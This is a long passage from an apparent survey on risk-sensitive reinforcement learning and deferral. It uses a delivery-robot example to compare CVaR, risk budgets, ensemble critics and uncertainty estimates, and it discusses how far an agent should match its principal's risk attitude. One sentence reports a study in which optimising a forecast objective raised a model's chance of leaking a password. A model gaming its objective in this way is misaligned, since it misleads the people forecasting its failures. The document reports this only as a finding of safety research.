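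Nesting can make an agent extremely cautious. In another of Gagne and Dayan's examples, a nested agent at the 10% level accepts a guaranteed loss of 4 because one route has a remote chance of losing 5. Even from halfway along that route, the chance is only 1 in 1,000. The agent gives the bad branch extra weight again at each step, so the unlikely loss dominates the route's rating at the start. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) describes the same tendency more favourably, as keeping the agent out of catastrophic states.

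However, *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) shows that nested CVaR can in general be either more or less cautious than static CVaR. Suppose the robot breaks down at the depot on 5% of trips, losing 100 points, and otherwise crosses blind. At the 5% level, a breakdown has a value of −100 and a crossing −92, so the trip's nested CVaR is −100. The trip's static CVaR is −176, because static CVaR also includes the crashes, which are much worse than breakdowns.

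Without discounting, entropic risk avoids the conflict because its static and nested forms coincide, as *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* notes. At β = 0.001, 100 crossings score about 337 under both forms, so the robot crosses every time, regardless of past crashes. According to *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025), entropic risk is the only risk measure that can be computed for the whole return by a step-by-step recursion like the one for expected return.

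With discounting, the two forms differ again. For a single crossing one step ahead, with γ = 0.9 and β = 0.01, the static rating is about −59 and the nested rating about −78. At β = 0.001, the ratings are 3.2 and 3.0. *Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a fixed policy this gap shrinks at least in proportion to β as β approaches zero.

They also prove that the Bellman operator for nested entropic risk is a contraction. Raising every future value by d raises the entropic rating by exactly d, and smaller increases can't raise it by more. So if two sets of estimates differ by at most d, their ratings also differ by at most d, and discounting reduces this to γd. Choosing the best action can't widen the gap. The nested criterion therefore has a unique solution, but a principal who cares about the whole discounted return may want a different policy.

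### Spending a risk budget

A risk budget caps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state during a run. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this a joint chance constraint. With a budget of 5 per cent, the robot can make five crossings, for a total crash risk of 4.9 per cent, and must detour at the other 95. Its expected return is 214.5, compared with 200 for detours alone.

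If crossings differ, the robot should use its risk budget on those that gain the most per unit of risk. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) treats dividing up risk as a problem of allocating a scarce resource. A crossing with a crash risk of 0.1 per cent gains about 7.5 points over the detour, while the usual one gains 2.9 and uses ten times as much of the budget.

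*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a budget for total risk to decide when a backup policy should take over from the learned policy. Before each action, the system estimates the chance of disaster if that action goes ahead and the backup policy makes every later decision. If that chance exceeds the step's allowance, the backup policy acts instead. If the allowances add up to no more than the budget and the backup policy is safe enough from the start, the total risk stays within the budget no matter how unsafe the learned policy is.

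An equal split gives each crossing an allowance of 0.05 per cent, so the robot never crosses. Goodall and Belardinelli also find this too cautious in general. A better method carries the unspent budget forward, but subtracting the risk of the whole remaining plan at every step would count future crossings repeatedly. They subtract only the immediate risk and then condition on survival. With budget b and immediate risk p, this gives

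new budget = (b − p) / (1 − p).

Starting from 5 per cent, the robot has 4.04 per cent left after one safe crossing and about 0.1 per cent after five. The next crossing needs 1 per cent, so the backup policy takes over.

In four small simulated tasks with known probabilities, the method scored higher than ProbShield, a rival method that divides risk among the possible next states. On one task it scored 26.3 against 19.0. Its measured safety was above the target on three tasks. On the fourth it was 95.1 per cent against a target of 96, a shortfall within the experiment's margin of error.

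The rule determines when the robot crosses. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets each step's limit using the remaining budget and time. If the robot divided the remaining budget by the remaining time, it would take 95 detours and then make the last five crossings. On a run with no end, the limits must shrink towards zero, so the robot must eventually stop taking any risk of a fixed size.

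The robot can exhaust its budget without anything going wrong. After five safe crossings, it may have to detour for the rest of the day. Calling an operator who can halt the traffic is then worth up to 4 points instead of 1.1. If roadworks close the detour, the backup policy can only choose the least dangerous action left, and the guarantee may fail. After a crash, the company needs a separate rule, because the formula covers only runs that have been safe so far.

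Budgets can also produce inconsistent plans. Suppose the company allows a 0.1 per cent risk per trip in the traffic-light example. Seen from the depot, crossing without lights adds only 5 per cent × 1 per cent = 0.05 per cent to the risk. But if the robot applies the same limit again at the wall, crossing breaks it, because the risk there is 1 per cent. Chow and Pavone carry the limit as part of the state and give each possible next state its own share. The robot could then accept up to 2 per cent risk when the lights are out and none when they work.

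Many algorithms limit the average cost of a run, not the chance of disaster. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives an example in which the best policy takes an action with a cost of 8 when the limit is 5, even though a lower-cost action is available. Lower costs on other runs keep the average within the limit. The paper calls this "stochastic self-destruction".

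Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25 per run. In the worst tenth of runs, the average cost was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies also exceeded the budget on average, but one whose average cost was only 19 still reached 139 in its worst tenth of runs.

Adding the remaining budget to the state did not solve the problem on the navigation task where Tetteh and Fleming tested it in detail, because returns collapsed before the worst runs came within the limit. On simulated walking and running tasks, several methods controlled the worst runs without losing much return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference lies in how often a policy can produce a run that is both safe and productive. Even if a robot knows its remaining budget, it needs useful actions it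 can still take after the budget runs out.

### Choosing a basis for handover

The table assumes that the fallback policy always takes the detour.

| Basis | Over 100 crossings | After several crashes | On a much longer run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR at 5% | Always hands over | May stop handing over | May allow crossing |
| Nested CVaR at 5% | Always hands over | No change | No change |
| Budget of 5% | Allows five crossings | Needs a separate rule | Allows a smaller share |

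The last column gives a strong reason not to use static CVaR for physical harm. In a run of roughly 1,500 crossings, always crossing starts to score higher than always taking the detour, even though the robot would crash about 15 times on average. This happens because the points from safe crossings offset the crashes in the total. Offsetting losses this way may be reasonable for money, but the people in those crashes don't benefit from the robot's punctual deliveries.

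Nested CVaR gives an operator a predictable rule, since the same crossing always leads to the same decision. But the principal can learn almost nothing from its rating of −9,200 about what is likely to happen. A budget is expressed directly as the chance of a crash, which makes it the best of the three for crashes. But like any limit on crash probability, it doesn't account for severity. It allows the plan with five crossings, which static CVaR at the 5% level rates at −270 and rejects.

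The principal also has to decide what counts as a run. A budget that allows a 5 per cent chance of a crash each day gives a 64 per cent chance of at least one crash over 20 days. Twenty robots, each with its own 5 per cent budget, would have the same chance of at least one crash in a single day.

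## Estimating the tail of outcomes in a learned agent

CVaR and a risk budget both depend on the odds of each outcome, which the robot has known so far. A robot that learns from experience has to estimate those odds, and disasters are the outcomes it has experienced least.

### Learning a distribution by its quantiles

A quantile is the point in a distribution that has a given share of outcomes below it, so VaR at the 5% level is the 5% quantile. In the method of *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017), a neural network outputs N quantiles of the return for each action instead of a single average. Training adjusts each predicted quantile to reduce the loss

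loss = |τ − 1[u < 0]| × L(u).

Here τ is the quantile's level, u is the observed return minus the prediction, and L(u) is roughly the size of the error. The term 1[u < 0] equals 1 if the return was below the prediction and 0 otherwise. For the 5% quantile, a return below the prediction counts 19 times as much as one the same distance above it, so the prediction settles where about one return in 20 falls below it.

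On a longer run, the robot updates its predictions before it knows the final return. As *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) sets out, it multiplies each quantile it predicts for the next state by the discount factor and adds the reward it has just received. The loss uses these sums in place of observed returns, so mistakes about later states spread back to earlier ones. The 2017 method also assumes that the robot will next choose the action with the best average. If a fallback policy will take over the dangerous decisions, the predicted tail will be worse than the real one.

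CVaR is then the average of the quantiles up to the chosen level, as in *Every minute counts* (2026), a paper on wind farm control. With 100 quantiles at levels of 0.5%, 1.5% and so on, a perfectly trained network's predictions for crossing are −500 at the lowest quantile and +10 at the other 99. The lowest five average −92, the correct CVaR at the 5% level.

The CVaR estimate depends heavily on the number of quantiles. With 20, the lowest is at the 2.5% level, where the return is already +10, so CVaR comes out at +10 and the estimate misses the crash. With 60, the lowest three quantiles average −160. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker* (2026) used 99 quantiles. The worst 1% contained just one of them, so training on CVaR at that level would have been the same as training on VaR.

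### A record without a crash

A finer set of quantiles can't make up for missing data. Suppose the robot has a record of 100 crossings and estimates CVaR at the 5% level by averaging the worst five.

| Crashes in the record | Probability | Estimated CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% | +10 |
| 1 | 37.0% | −92 |
| 2 | 18.5% | −194 |
| 3 or more | 7.9% | −296 or worse |

The estimates average almost exactly −92, but a robot with only one record gets an estimate of +10 more than a third of the time, the same as for a road with no traffic. In those cases, an alarm set at −50 would stay silent at a crossing where it should always go off.

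If a robot has a 1 in 100 chance of crashing on each crossing, it needs 299 crossings before the chance of having had no crashes falls below 5 per cent. If the chance of crashing is 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 crossings.

### Disagreement between several critics

Some systems train an ensemble of separate critics, which are networks that predict returns, and treat disagreement among them as a warning. The critics should agree where data are plentiful and may disagree elsewhere. The driving system in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) treats this disagreement as epistemic uncertainty and the spread within the predicted distributions as aleatoric uncertainty. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) measures disagreement separately at each quantile, then combines the quantiles in the tail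 into a bound on CVaR.

The driving system also trains each critic on a random part of the data. If the robot's record contains one crash and each critic is trained on a random half of the record, about half of the critics will have the crash in their training data, and the ensemble's predictions will disagree. But if the record contains no crash, every critic may predict +10, in which case the disagreement is zero.

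Critics can also converge for reasons unrelated to the evidence. To prevent this, *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) adds a training term that pushes the critics' average predictions apart. How much the critics disagree then depends partly on how heavily the designer weights that term.

Stachowicz and Levine (2024) combine both signals in one number in *RACER*. They average the critics' predicted distributions into a mixture and take the mixture's CVaR. They prove that this CVaR is never higher than the average of the critics' separate CVaRs, so disagreement can only make the agent more cautious.

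Suppose four critics predict a safe crossing with certainty and a fifth predicts a 20% chance of a crash. The CVaR at the 5% level is +10 for each of the first four and −500 for the fifth, an average of −92. The mixture of the five predictions has a 4% crash rate, which gives a CVaR of −398.

Stachowicz and Levine trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast off-road. Its speed limit started low and rose as the CVaR of faster driving improved. They also trained the critics to make less certain predictions for speeds beyond the limit. The table shows simulated results, averaged over five training runs.

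| Version | Rollovers, flat ground | Rollovers, bumpy ground | Final speed, flat ground (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm (SAC) | 287 | 363 | 5.87 |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 165 | 6.10 |
| RACER | 69 | 100 | 6.81 |

On the real car, RACER had two failures in training and the standard algorithm had four. These numbers are too small to prove much, but the simulations are good evidence that including disagreement between critics reduces failures. In one simulated rollover, only one critic predicted the danger. Its prediction caused most of the sharp fall in CVaR, while the average prediction stayed high.

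The simulated cars rolled over dozens of times during training, so the critics had plenty of rollovers to learn from. A delivery robot can't learn about crashes by crashing repeatedly.

### Extrapolating from smaller losses

Extreme value theory estimates rare, severe losses from milder and more common ones. In its peaks-over-threshold method, the analyst chooses a bad but fairly common return, u, and records how far each worse outcome falls below it. A curve called the generalised Pareto distribution then describes these shortfalls:

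share of shortfalls larger than y = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ stretches the curve, and a higher shape parameter ξ makes extreme shortfalls more common. For many kinds of distribution, the true tail approaches this curve as the threshold becomes more extreme. If a share p of all outcomes falls below u, then for any level α smaller than p,

CVaR = u − σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + ((p/α)^ξ − 1)/ξ].

Suppose the robot has made 1,000 trips and one in ten had a return below −20. The analyst can fit the curve to 100 shortfalls, although only one trip falls in the worst 0.1%. If σ is 10 and ξ is 0.25, CVaR at the 0.1% level is about −149. With the same σ, it would be about −76 as ξ approached 0 and −258 at ξ = 0.4. A modest error in the shape parameter ξ can therefore change the estimate substantially. A milder threshold gives the analyst more data, but the curve may fit them less well.

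Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, used this estimate to train neural networks. An earlier version had to change each of the policy's parameters separately to measure its effect on risk, which is impractical for a large network. The new version calculates all the effects together by automatic differentiation. A series of statistical tests chooses the threshold, and if no threshold passes, the method averages the worst observed outcomes instead.

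The proof that the estimate converges to the true CVaR assumes that the tail beyond the threshold follows the curve exactly. It also assumes that ξ is below 1/2, which keeps the variance finite. Pérez Mendoza and Godin point out that passing the tests doesn't establish that the tail follows the curve exactly.

In their main experiment, Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained two agents to hedge an option on a simulated share that occasionally jumps in price. Both agents minimised the average loss over the worst 0.1% of outcomes, but one used the extreme value estimate and the other used only the observed outcomes. Over 100,000 ordinary test runs, each gained 1.31 on average. Pérez Mendoza and Godin then tested the agents on 3,000 runs in which the option's payoff was in its top 0.1%.

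| Loss in the extreme runs | Observed outcomes only | Extreme value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Median | 16.52 | 9.13 |
| 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The advantage persisted whether the agents trained on 50,000 or 400,000 simulated runs. It is harder to tell whether the method lowers overall risk. In a separate comparison, agents trained in the two ways had similar CVaRs on ordinary validation data, even at the 0.1% level. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that the result for extreme runs should not be read as an equal reduction in overall risk.

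The method doesn't suit the blind crossing, where the return is either +10 or −500. Without a crash, every recorded return is +10, so there are no smaller losses to extrapolate from. The robot would need to record something that varies gradually, such as how many seconds separated it from the nearest car.

### Training agents whose failures people can forecast

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses a gradual measure of this kind. It starts from a forecasting method by Jones and colleagues (2025) that scores each test input by how close the system came to failing. The method fits a straight line to the highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of inputs that scored above it. For example, if one crossing in 10 has a near-miss score above 2 and one in 100 has a score above 4, the line predicts that one in 10,000 will score above 8.

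The forecast is too low if the test set lacks a rare but dangerous kind of input. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on eleven language models, using real user prompts marked as toxic and the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models.

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large collection of inputs into a small test set and a large set that represents deployment. They use the test set to forecast the worst scores in the deployment set, then train the model to reduce the forecast error. A model could also reduce this error by becoming predictably dangerous. In one experiment with a language model, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest probability of leaking a password rose from about 0.11 to over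 0.5. They therefore block any part of an update that would raise a risk score, although an update can still raise one indirectly.

In a grid world, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding traps. Only about 0.15 per cent of layouts contained traps, so most test sets of 96 layouts had none. The new method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, but training the agent only to earn more reward cut it by a factor of 15. When both forecasts also had a correction learned from past errors, the new method cut the error by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for reward training. The new method also reduced the worst loss on new layouts by a factor of 3.5.

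This would make a deferral system easier to check before release, but it doesn't solve the robot's problem. The large training collection has to include the rare hazard, so someone must already know about it. The grid world also has no randomness and the agent can see the traps, so the agent's failures come from poor learning, not irreducible risk.

### Why the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate

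A robot might be able to divide its uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, which it would collect data to reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty, which would be its reason to defer. The usual method measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The entropy of the critics' averaged prediction is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of their separate predictions counts as aleatoric, and the rest of the total counts as epistemic.

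Suppose one critic estimates the crash rate at 1 per cent and another at 5 per cent. The total uncertainty is 0.194 bits, of which 0.184 count as aleatoric and only 0.011 as epistemic, so by this measure about 94 per cent of it is irreducible. But the robot should cross if the first estimate is right and take the detour if the second is. If the two are equally likely to be right, learning which one is would gain the robot 1.45 points on average.

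Both parts come from the same predictions, and for rare events they can vary little independently of each other. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that with N critics, the two parts constrain each other whenever the aleatoric part is at most 1/N bits. When the critics are very confident, the aleatoric part must be the larger. A known crash rate of 1 per cent has an entropy of 0.081 bits, so the constraint applies to ensembles of 12 or fewer critics. In experiments with image classifiers, the epistemic share also shrank as the networks grew, to about 20 per cent in the largest.

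*Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) reports a proof of a more basic limit, that no calculation from the final predicted probabilities alone can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A robot that is certain the crash rate is 3 per cent and a robot that considers 1 and 5 per cent equally likely both predict a 3 per cent chance of a crash on the next crossing. The paper's proposed workaround is to learn the two estimates with separate parameters and train the aleatoric one on an outside measure of ambiguity. Kumar and colleagues' robot arm avoided the problem in a similar way, by using two triggers that measured different things.

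The most direct test comes from Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They took inputs from 13 real datasets and generated the outcomes themselves, so they knew the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They then had 17 methods rank the inputs by each kind of uncertainty and measured how closely the rankings matched the true ones, where a correlation of 1 is perfect. The correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty, but only from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty.

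Earlier work may have overstated how hard it is to separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a large 2024 benchmark in which estimates of the two had a rank correlation of at least 0.88 on a standard set of images. The estimates could be correlated without being wrong, because noisy inputs may also be unfamiliar. A better test is whether each estimate stays the same when only the other kind of uncertainty changes. Wizgall and colleagues found that the true values of the two uncertainties in their data were correlated at 0.42, and that the estimates were less entangled than the earlier work suggested.

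This objection weakens the evidence from correlations, but the low scores for epistemic uncertainty remain. Most of the methods measured how much the model's plausible predictions differed and missed errors that all those predictions shared. A model too simple to represent a hazard can therefore be confidently wrong. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that the usual split between the two can also be badly wrong when the dataset is small, because it estimates how uncertainty would fall with unlimited data and the model has to generate those data itself. For example, a robot that has never recorded a crash may simulate ten thousand more crossings without one.

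### Keeping every plausible crash rate

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that are plausible given the evidence. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) builds credal sets from relative likelihood, which compares how well each candidate explains the data with how well the best one does.

After k safe crossings, the best-fitting crash rate is zero, but a crash rate of p would produce the same record with probability (1 − p)^k. If the robot keeps every rate that makes the record at least a twentieth as likely as the best-fitting rate does, it keeps all rates up to 1 − 0.05^(1/k), which is 2.95% after 100 safe crossings. At that rate, the CVaR of crossing at the 5% level is −291, whereas the observed outcomes alone give +10.

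In the driving experiment, an agent can reach a target by a short route through three hazardous cells or by a longer, safe route. The short route has the better average outcome but ends in a crash on about 27 per cent of drives. The agent plans from a fixed dataset that includes only k observations of each hazardous cell.

| Agent | Few observations of the hazard | Many observations |
|---|---|---|
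| Best-fitting crash rate, highest average | Takes the short route | Takes the short route |
| Best-fitting crash rate, CVaR | Takes the short route if no crash is on record | Takes the safe route |
| Credal set, CVaR | Takes the safe route | Takes the safe route |

The second and third agents have the same attitude to risk, so the difference between them comes from how they treat missing evidence. If the three cells are equally dangerous, each has a crash rate of about 10 per cent. Five observations of each cell would then include no crashes in any of the three 21 per cent of the time, and in those cases the second agent would drive into the hazard. The credal agent never crashed at any value of k.

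However, an agent that always took the long route would have done equally well. The short route was dangerous, so the experiment can't show how often the credal agent would avoid a harmless one.

Löhr and colleagues also tested whether their credal sets grow when the data become unfamiliar. As they corrupted microscope images of blood cells, a classifier became less accurate and their credal sets grew substantially, while sets from rival methods, most of which use ensembles, barely grew. Their sets depend on how many similar examples the training data contain, which gives some protection when all the critics are wrong at once.

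### What a deferral rule can rely on

A rule for handing over is safer if it uses a measure that responds to both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty without having to separate them. A rule that uses only the aleatoric estimate can miss a hazard that has never appeared in the data, while one that uses only epistemic uncertainty lets the robot cross once it has learned that the crash rate is 1 per cent.

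One option is a total tail estimate, which averages over all plausible crash rates before calculating CVaR, much as RACER averages over critics. If the robot starts by treating every crash rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the average rate after k safe crossings is 1/(k + 2). The other option uses the worst rate in a credal set. The table compares both with an estimate from observed outcomes alone. In each case, an alarm goes off when CVaR at the 5% level is below −50.

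| Basis of the estimate | CVaR after 100 safe crossings | Safe crossings needed to silence the alarm | Chance of that many in a row at the blind crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed outcomes | +10 | 1 | 99% |
| Average over crash rates | −90 | 168 | 18% |
| Worst plausible rate | −291 | 508 | 0.6% |

The last column gives the chance that the robot makes enough safe crossings to stop the alarm when the true crash rate is 1 per cent. Reducing this chance leads to more false alarms, as the third column shows. On a road with no traffic, every alarm is false, and each one loses 8 points if the robot then takes the detour. The worst-case rule requires about three times as many safe crossings as the average, but is about 30 times less likely to miss the danger.

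More data reduce the excess caution. In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhou (2025) study agents that apply CVaR to their uncertainty about the model. They prove that the resulting pessimism is greater for more risk-averse agents and shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations, so four times as much data halves it. But their agent, like Cohen and Hutter's, is not cautious about chance within a model, so it would cross given enough data. The two rules in the table would not cross even after 10,000 recorded crossings with 100 crashes, because their estimates would be about −93 and −119, which would still set off both alarms.

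The robot can't collect this evidence if every alarm sends it on the detour. Unless someone else supplies the evidence, for example from traffic counts or crossings under human control, a false alarm on a harmless road will never stop.

The worst case also covers only the possibilities the designer included. Suppose the robot has made 1,000 safe crossings on open roads and treats the blind crossing as another of the same kind. Its highest plausible crash rate is then 0.3 per cent, which gives a CVaR of about −21, and the alarm does not go off. To prevent this, the robot has to recognise that a wall makes the crossing different.

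Splitting the uncertainty can still help the robot or its operator decide what to do after an alarm, such as gathering more records or looking for a safer option. If the split is wrong, they may waste time on data that don't help, but the mistake won't make the robot cross.

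## How much risk the principal is willing to accept

Even with a perfect estimate of the crash rate, the robot would not know whether its principal wants it to cross. Two people can want the same things equally strongly, agree on the odds and still choose differently. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a popular new restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Both think they have about a 50 per cent chance of getting a table at the new restaurant, while the mediocre one takes reservations. Nate tries the new restaurant, which has the higher expected value, but Kate books a table at the mediocre one.

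Most people give up some expected value for safety. In a 2002 experiment by Holt and Laury, people made ten choices between a safer gamble, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payment rose from 10 per cent in the first choice to 100 per cent in the last. A risk-neutral person would take the safer gamble four times and then switch. Depending on the version, 56 to 81 per cent of people switched later, and 6 to 15 per cent switched earlier. A robot that maximises expected return by default will therefore probably take more risk than most people would choose for themselves.

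### Different kinds of caution

People can dislike risk for different reasons. An ambiguity-averse person dislikes not knowing the odds. If that is their only reason for caution, they would let the robot cross at a known crash rate of 1 per cent. They might refuse if the rate was equally likely to be 0 or 2 per cent, although the average is the same, but better traffic records could change their mind.

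Other people ignore very unlikely outcomes, whether good or bad, so they turn down long shots such as lottery tickets but are reckless at the crossing. A principal who disregards any chance of 1 per cent or less would treat crossing as a sure +10.

Clatterbuck and colleagues concentrate on people who care more about avoiding the worst outcomes than about gaining the best ones. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility (REU) describes this attitude. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight:

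REU = x₁ + r(p₂) × (x₂ − x₁) + r(p₃) × (x₃ − x₂) + …

Here x₁ is the worst outcome, x₂ is the next worst, and so on. p₂ is the chance of getting at least x₂, and the function r turns each chance into a weight. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's working example is r(p) = p², which gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst case.

If returns measure utility, this function rates crossing at −500 + 0.99² × 510 = −0.15. The detour's return is certain, so it still rates 2, and the robot should take it. Crossing and the detour tie at an exponent of about 1.57, and higher exponents favour the detour. Matching CVaR's rating of −92 at the 5% level would take an exponent of about 22. Buchak's example is therefore much less risk-averse than CVaR at that level, but it leads to the same choice.

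Economists often build risk aversion into utility by assuming that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, but this can't explain a pattern that Maurice Allais described in 1953. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million.

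In both choices, people can trade an 11 per cent chance of $1 million for a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. They refuse when they could have the million for certain and accept otherwise, so expected utility can't explain both choices, whatever utilities it assigns to the sums. REU can explain them by giving the chances different weights, for example by squaring them. If $5 million is worth twice as much to someone as $1 million, the certain million then scores 1 and the gamble 0.99. In the other pair, the chance of $5 million scores 0.02 and the chance of $1 million about 0.012.

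### Copying the principal or fixing the attitude in advance

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to give an agent an attitude to risk. A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's attitude. The developer of an off-the-shelf tool sets or limits its attitude, and users choose among the tools on offer.

The case for a proxy is strongest when the agent acts in someone's name, for example by sending their emails. Copying the principal's attitude to risk also makes sense if people care about risk for its own sake. Suppose a financial adviser secretly makes a reckless bet with a client's retirement savings and wins slightly more than a safe investment would have earned. The client has lost no money, but still has a complaint if they object to anyone gambling with their savings.

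The case for a tool is that people's attitudes to risk can work against their own aims. Someone who always chooses the safest investment will probably retire with much less money. In figures from the broker Charles Schwab for 1970 to 2014, a conservative model portfolio would have turned $10,000 into about $390,000, and an aggressive one into about $892,000. The aggressive portfolio's largest loss was 44.4 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for the conservative one. A developer can publish a record like this for each tool, but not for an agent that adapts to one person.

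Some users' attitudes to risk are also too reckless to copy. A self-driving car shouldn't go 30 mph over the speed limit just because its owner would. Clatterbuck and colleagues favour the tool model overall, partly for this reason and partly because reliable data on a user's attitude are hard to get.

They also list compromises, including an agent that copies its user's attitude to risk within limits set by the developer. This compromise suits the delivery robot well. If a crash really loses 500 points, even a risk-neutral principal should refuse to cross when the chance of a crash is above about 1.57 per cent. A developer who blocks crossings above that level rules out only choices that lose on average, and the company that owns the robot can still decide how cautious to be below it.

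When nobody knows the principal's attitude to risk, Buchak would have the agent assume the most risk-averse attitude that is reasonable. She compares this to a carpool driver who finds that the rear seat belts are broken. The driver would need every passenger's permission to set off without repairing them, but could repair them and arrive late without asking, even if all the passengers would have preferred to go.

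Clatterbuck and colleagues object that missing a good outcome is also a harm, and that giving it less weight than a loss is a risk-averse judgement. An overcautious adviser deprives a client of gains the client was willing to take risks for. The objection is fair when the same person receives the gains and bears the losses. At the crossing, an agent that assumes its principal is cautious gives up the 1.45 points it would gain on average by asking, but much of the risk falls on somebody who gains nothing from a faster delivery.

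### People who never agreed to the risk

A company can accept the risk of losing its own robot, but the driver of the hidden car may not have accepted the risk of a collision. Suppose the company bears 100 of the 500 points lost in a crash and the driver bears the other 400. If the company counts only its own loss, crossing is worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9. A risk-neutral company would then cross at any crash risk up to about 7.3 per cent, instead of 1.57 per cent. Asking the company how much risk it will accept can't correct this, because its answer may reflect only its own losses.

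A cautious principal can make things worse for other people, depending on what the principal fears. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a passenger who very much wants to avoid being late. A car that acted on this attitude might speed, because speeding gives the best chance of arriving on time. Similarly, a company that dreaded late deliveries might want its robot to cross.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Ordinary traffic arguably qualifies, since drivers endanger one another but all get to travel. The robot's crossing is harder to justify to the driver when the robot could remove the risk by taking a detour and delivering late.

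Agents that take more risks than people do can also pressure everyone else to take more risks. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this to traffic in Chicago, which sometimes moves 20 mph over the limit. Cautious drivers then have to go faster than they think is safe, because driving much slower than the cars around them is also dangerous.

Automation may change which attitude to risk is reasonable. Many people would refuse one coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750 but accept a hundred of them, since the chance of losing money overall is only about 7 per cent. An agent that makes thousands of small financial decisions therefore has less reason to be cautious about each one. This doesn't apply to collisions, because a hundred safe crossings don't offset the harm to the driver in a later crash.

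### Who answers for an accepted risk

Some philosophers worry that autonomous machines create responsibility gaps, in which a machine causes harm and nobody is to blame. Robert Sparrow argues that the developer and the user can't control what an autonomous system does, and that it makes no sense to blame the system. Sven Nyholm replies that machines usually act together with the people who supervise them. He compares them to a child and an adult who rob a bank together. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult planned the robbery and would step in if necessary, so the adult is responsible.

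Nyholm's reply works well for the robot, because whoever approved its rule for crossings can answer for the risk. It works less well when an organisation accepts a risk on behalf of an employee who doesn't know about it.

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018 while a safety driver was supervising it. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board, would probably have prevented the crash. Uber's replacement system delayed hard braking by one second to avoid false alarms. Just before impact, the car was travelling at 39 mph, or about 17 metres per second. Uber had therefore chosen, before the journey began, to expose people on the road to more risk in exchange for fewer unnecessary stops.

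Vasquez said she believed the original braking system was on, and the car alerted her only 0.2 seconds before impact. The safety board found that distraction by her phone was the probable cause, although its chair also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that she was the right person to bear moral responsibility, whatever her legal position. If she thought the braking system was working, she could hardly have accepted the risk of driving without it.

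Other fields separate the estimate of a risk from the decision to accept it. A surgeon explains how likely a complication is, and the patient decides whether to have the operation. In safety engineering, analysts estimate the risk that remains after all the protective measures, and an authorized manager signs to accept it. US rules require operators of workplace retirement plans to show each investment's returns over one, five and ten years beside a market benchmark, in a form that makes the options easy to compare, and savers choose among them.

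A robot's developer could similarly publish the number of crashes per 10,000 crossings at each setting, and a named manager at the company could choose the setting. The manager's decision would resemble an engineering sign-off more than a patient's consent, because a patient accepts a risk to their own body.

### Finding out how much risk is acceptable

The three main ways to measure a person's attitude to risk are offering them gambles, observing their behaviour and asking them directly. Gambles seem the most precise, because the point at which someone switches from the safe option to the risky one gives a number. But Holt and Laury found that people were more cautious with real money than in imaginary choices, and that they became more cautious as the stakes rose only when the money was real. A manager asked about imaginary crashes might therefore accept more risk in their answers than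 they would in practice.

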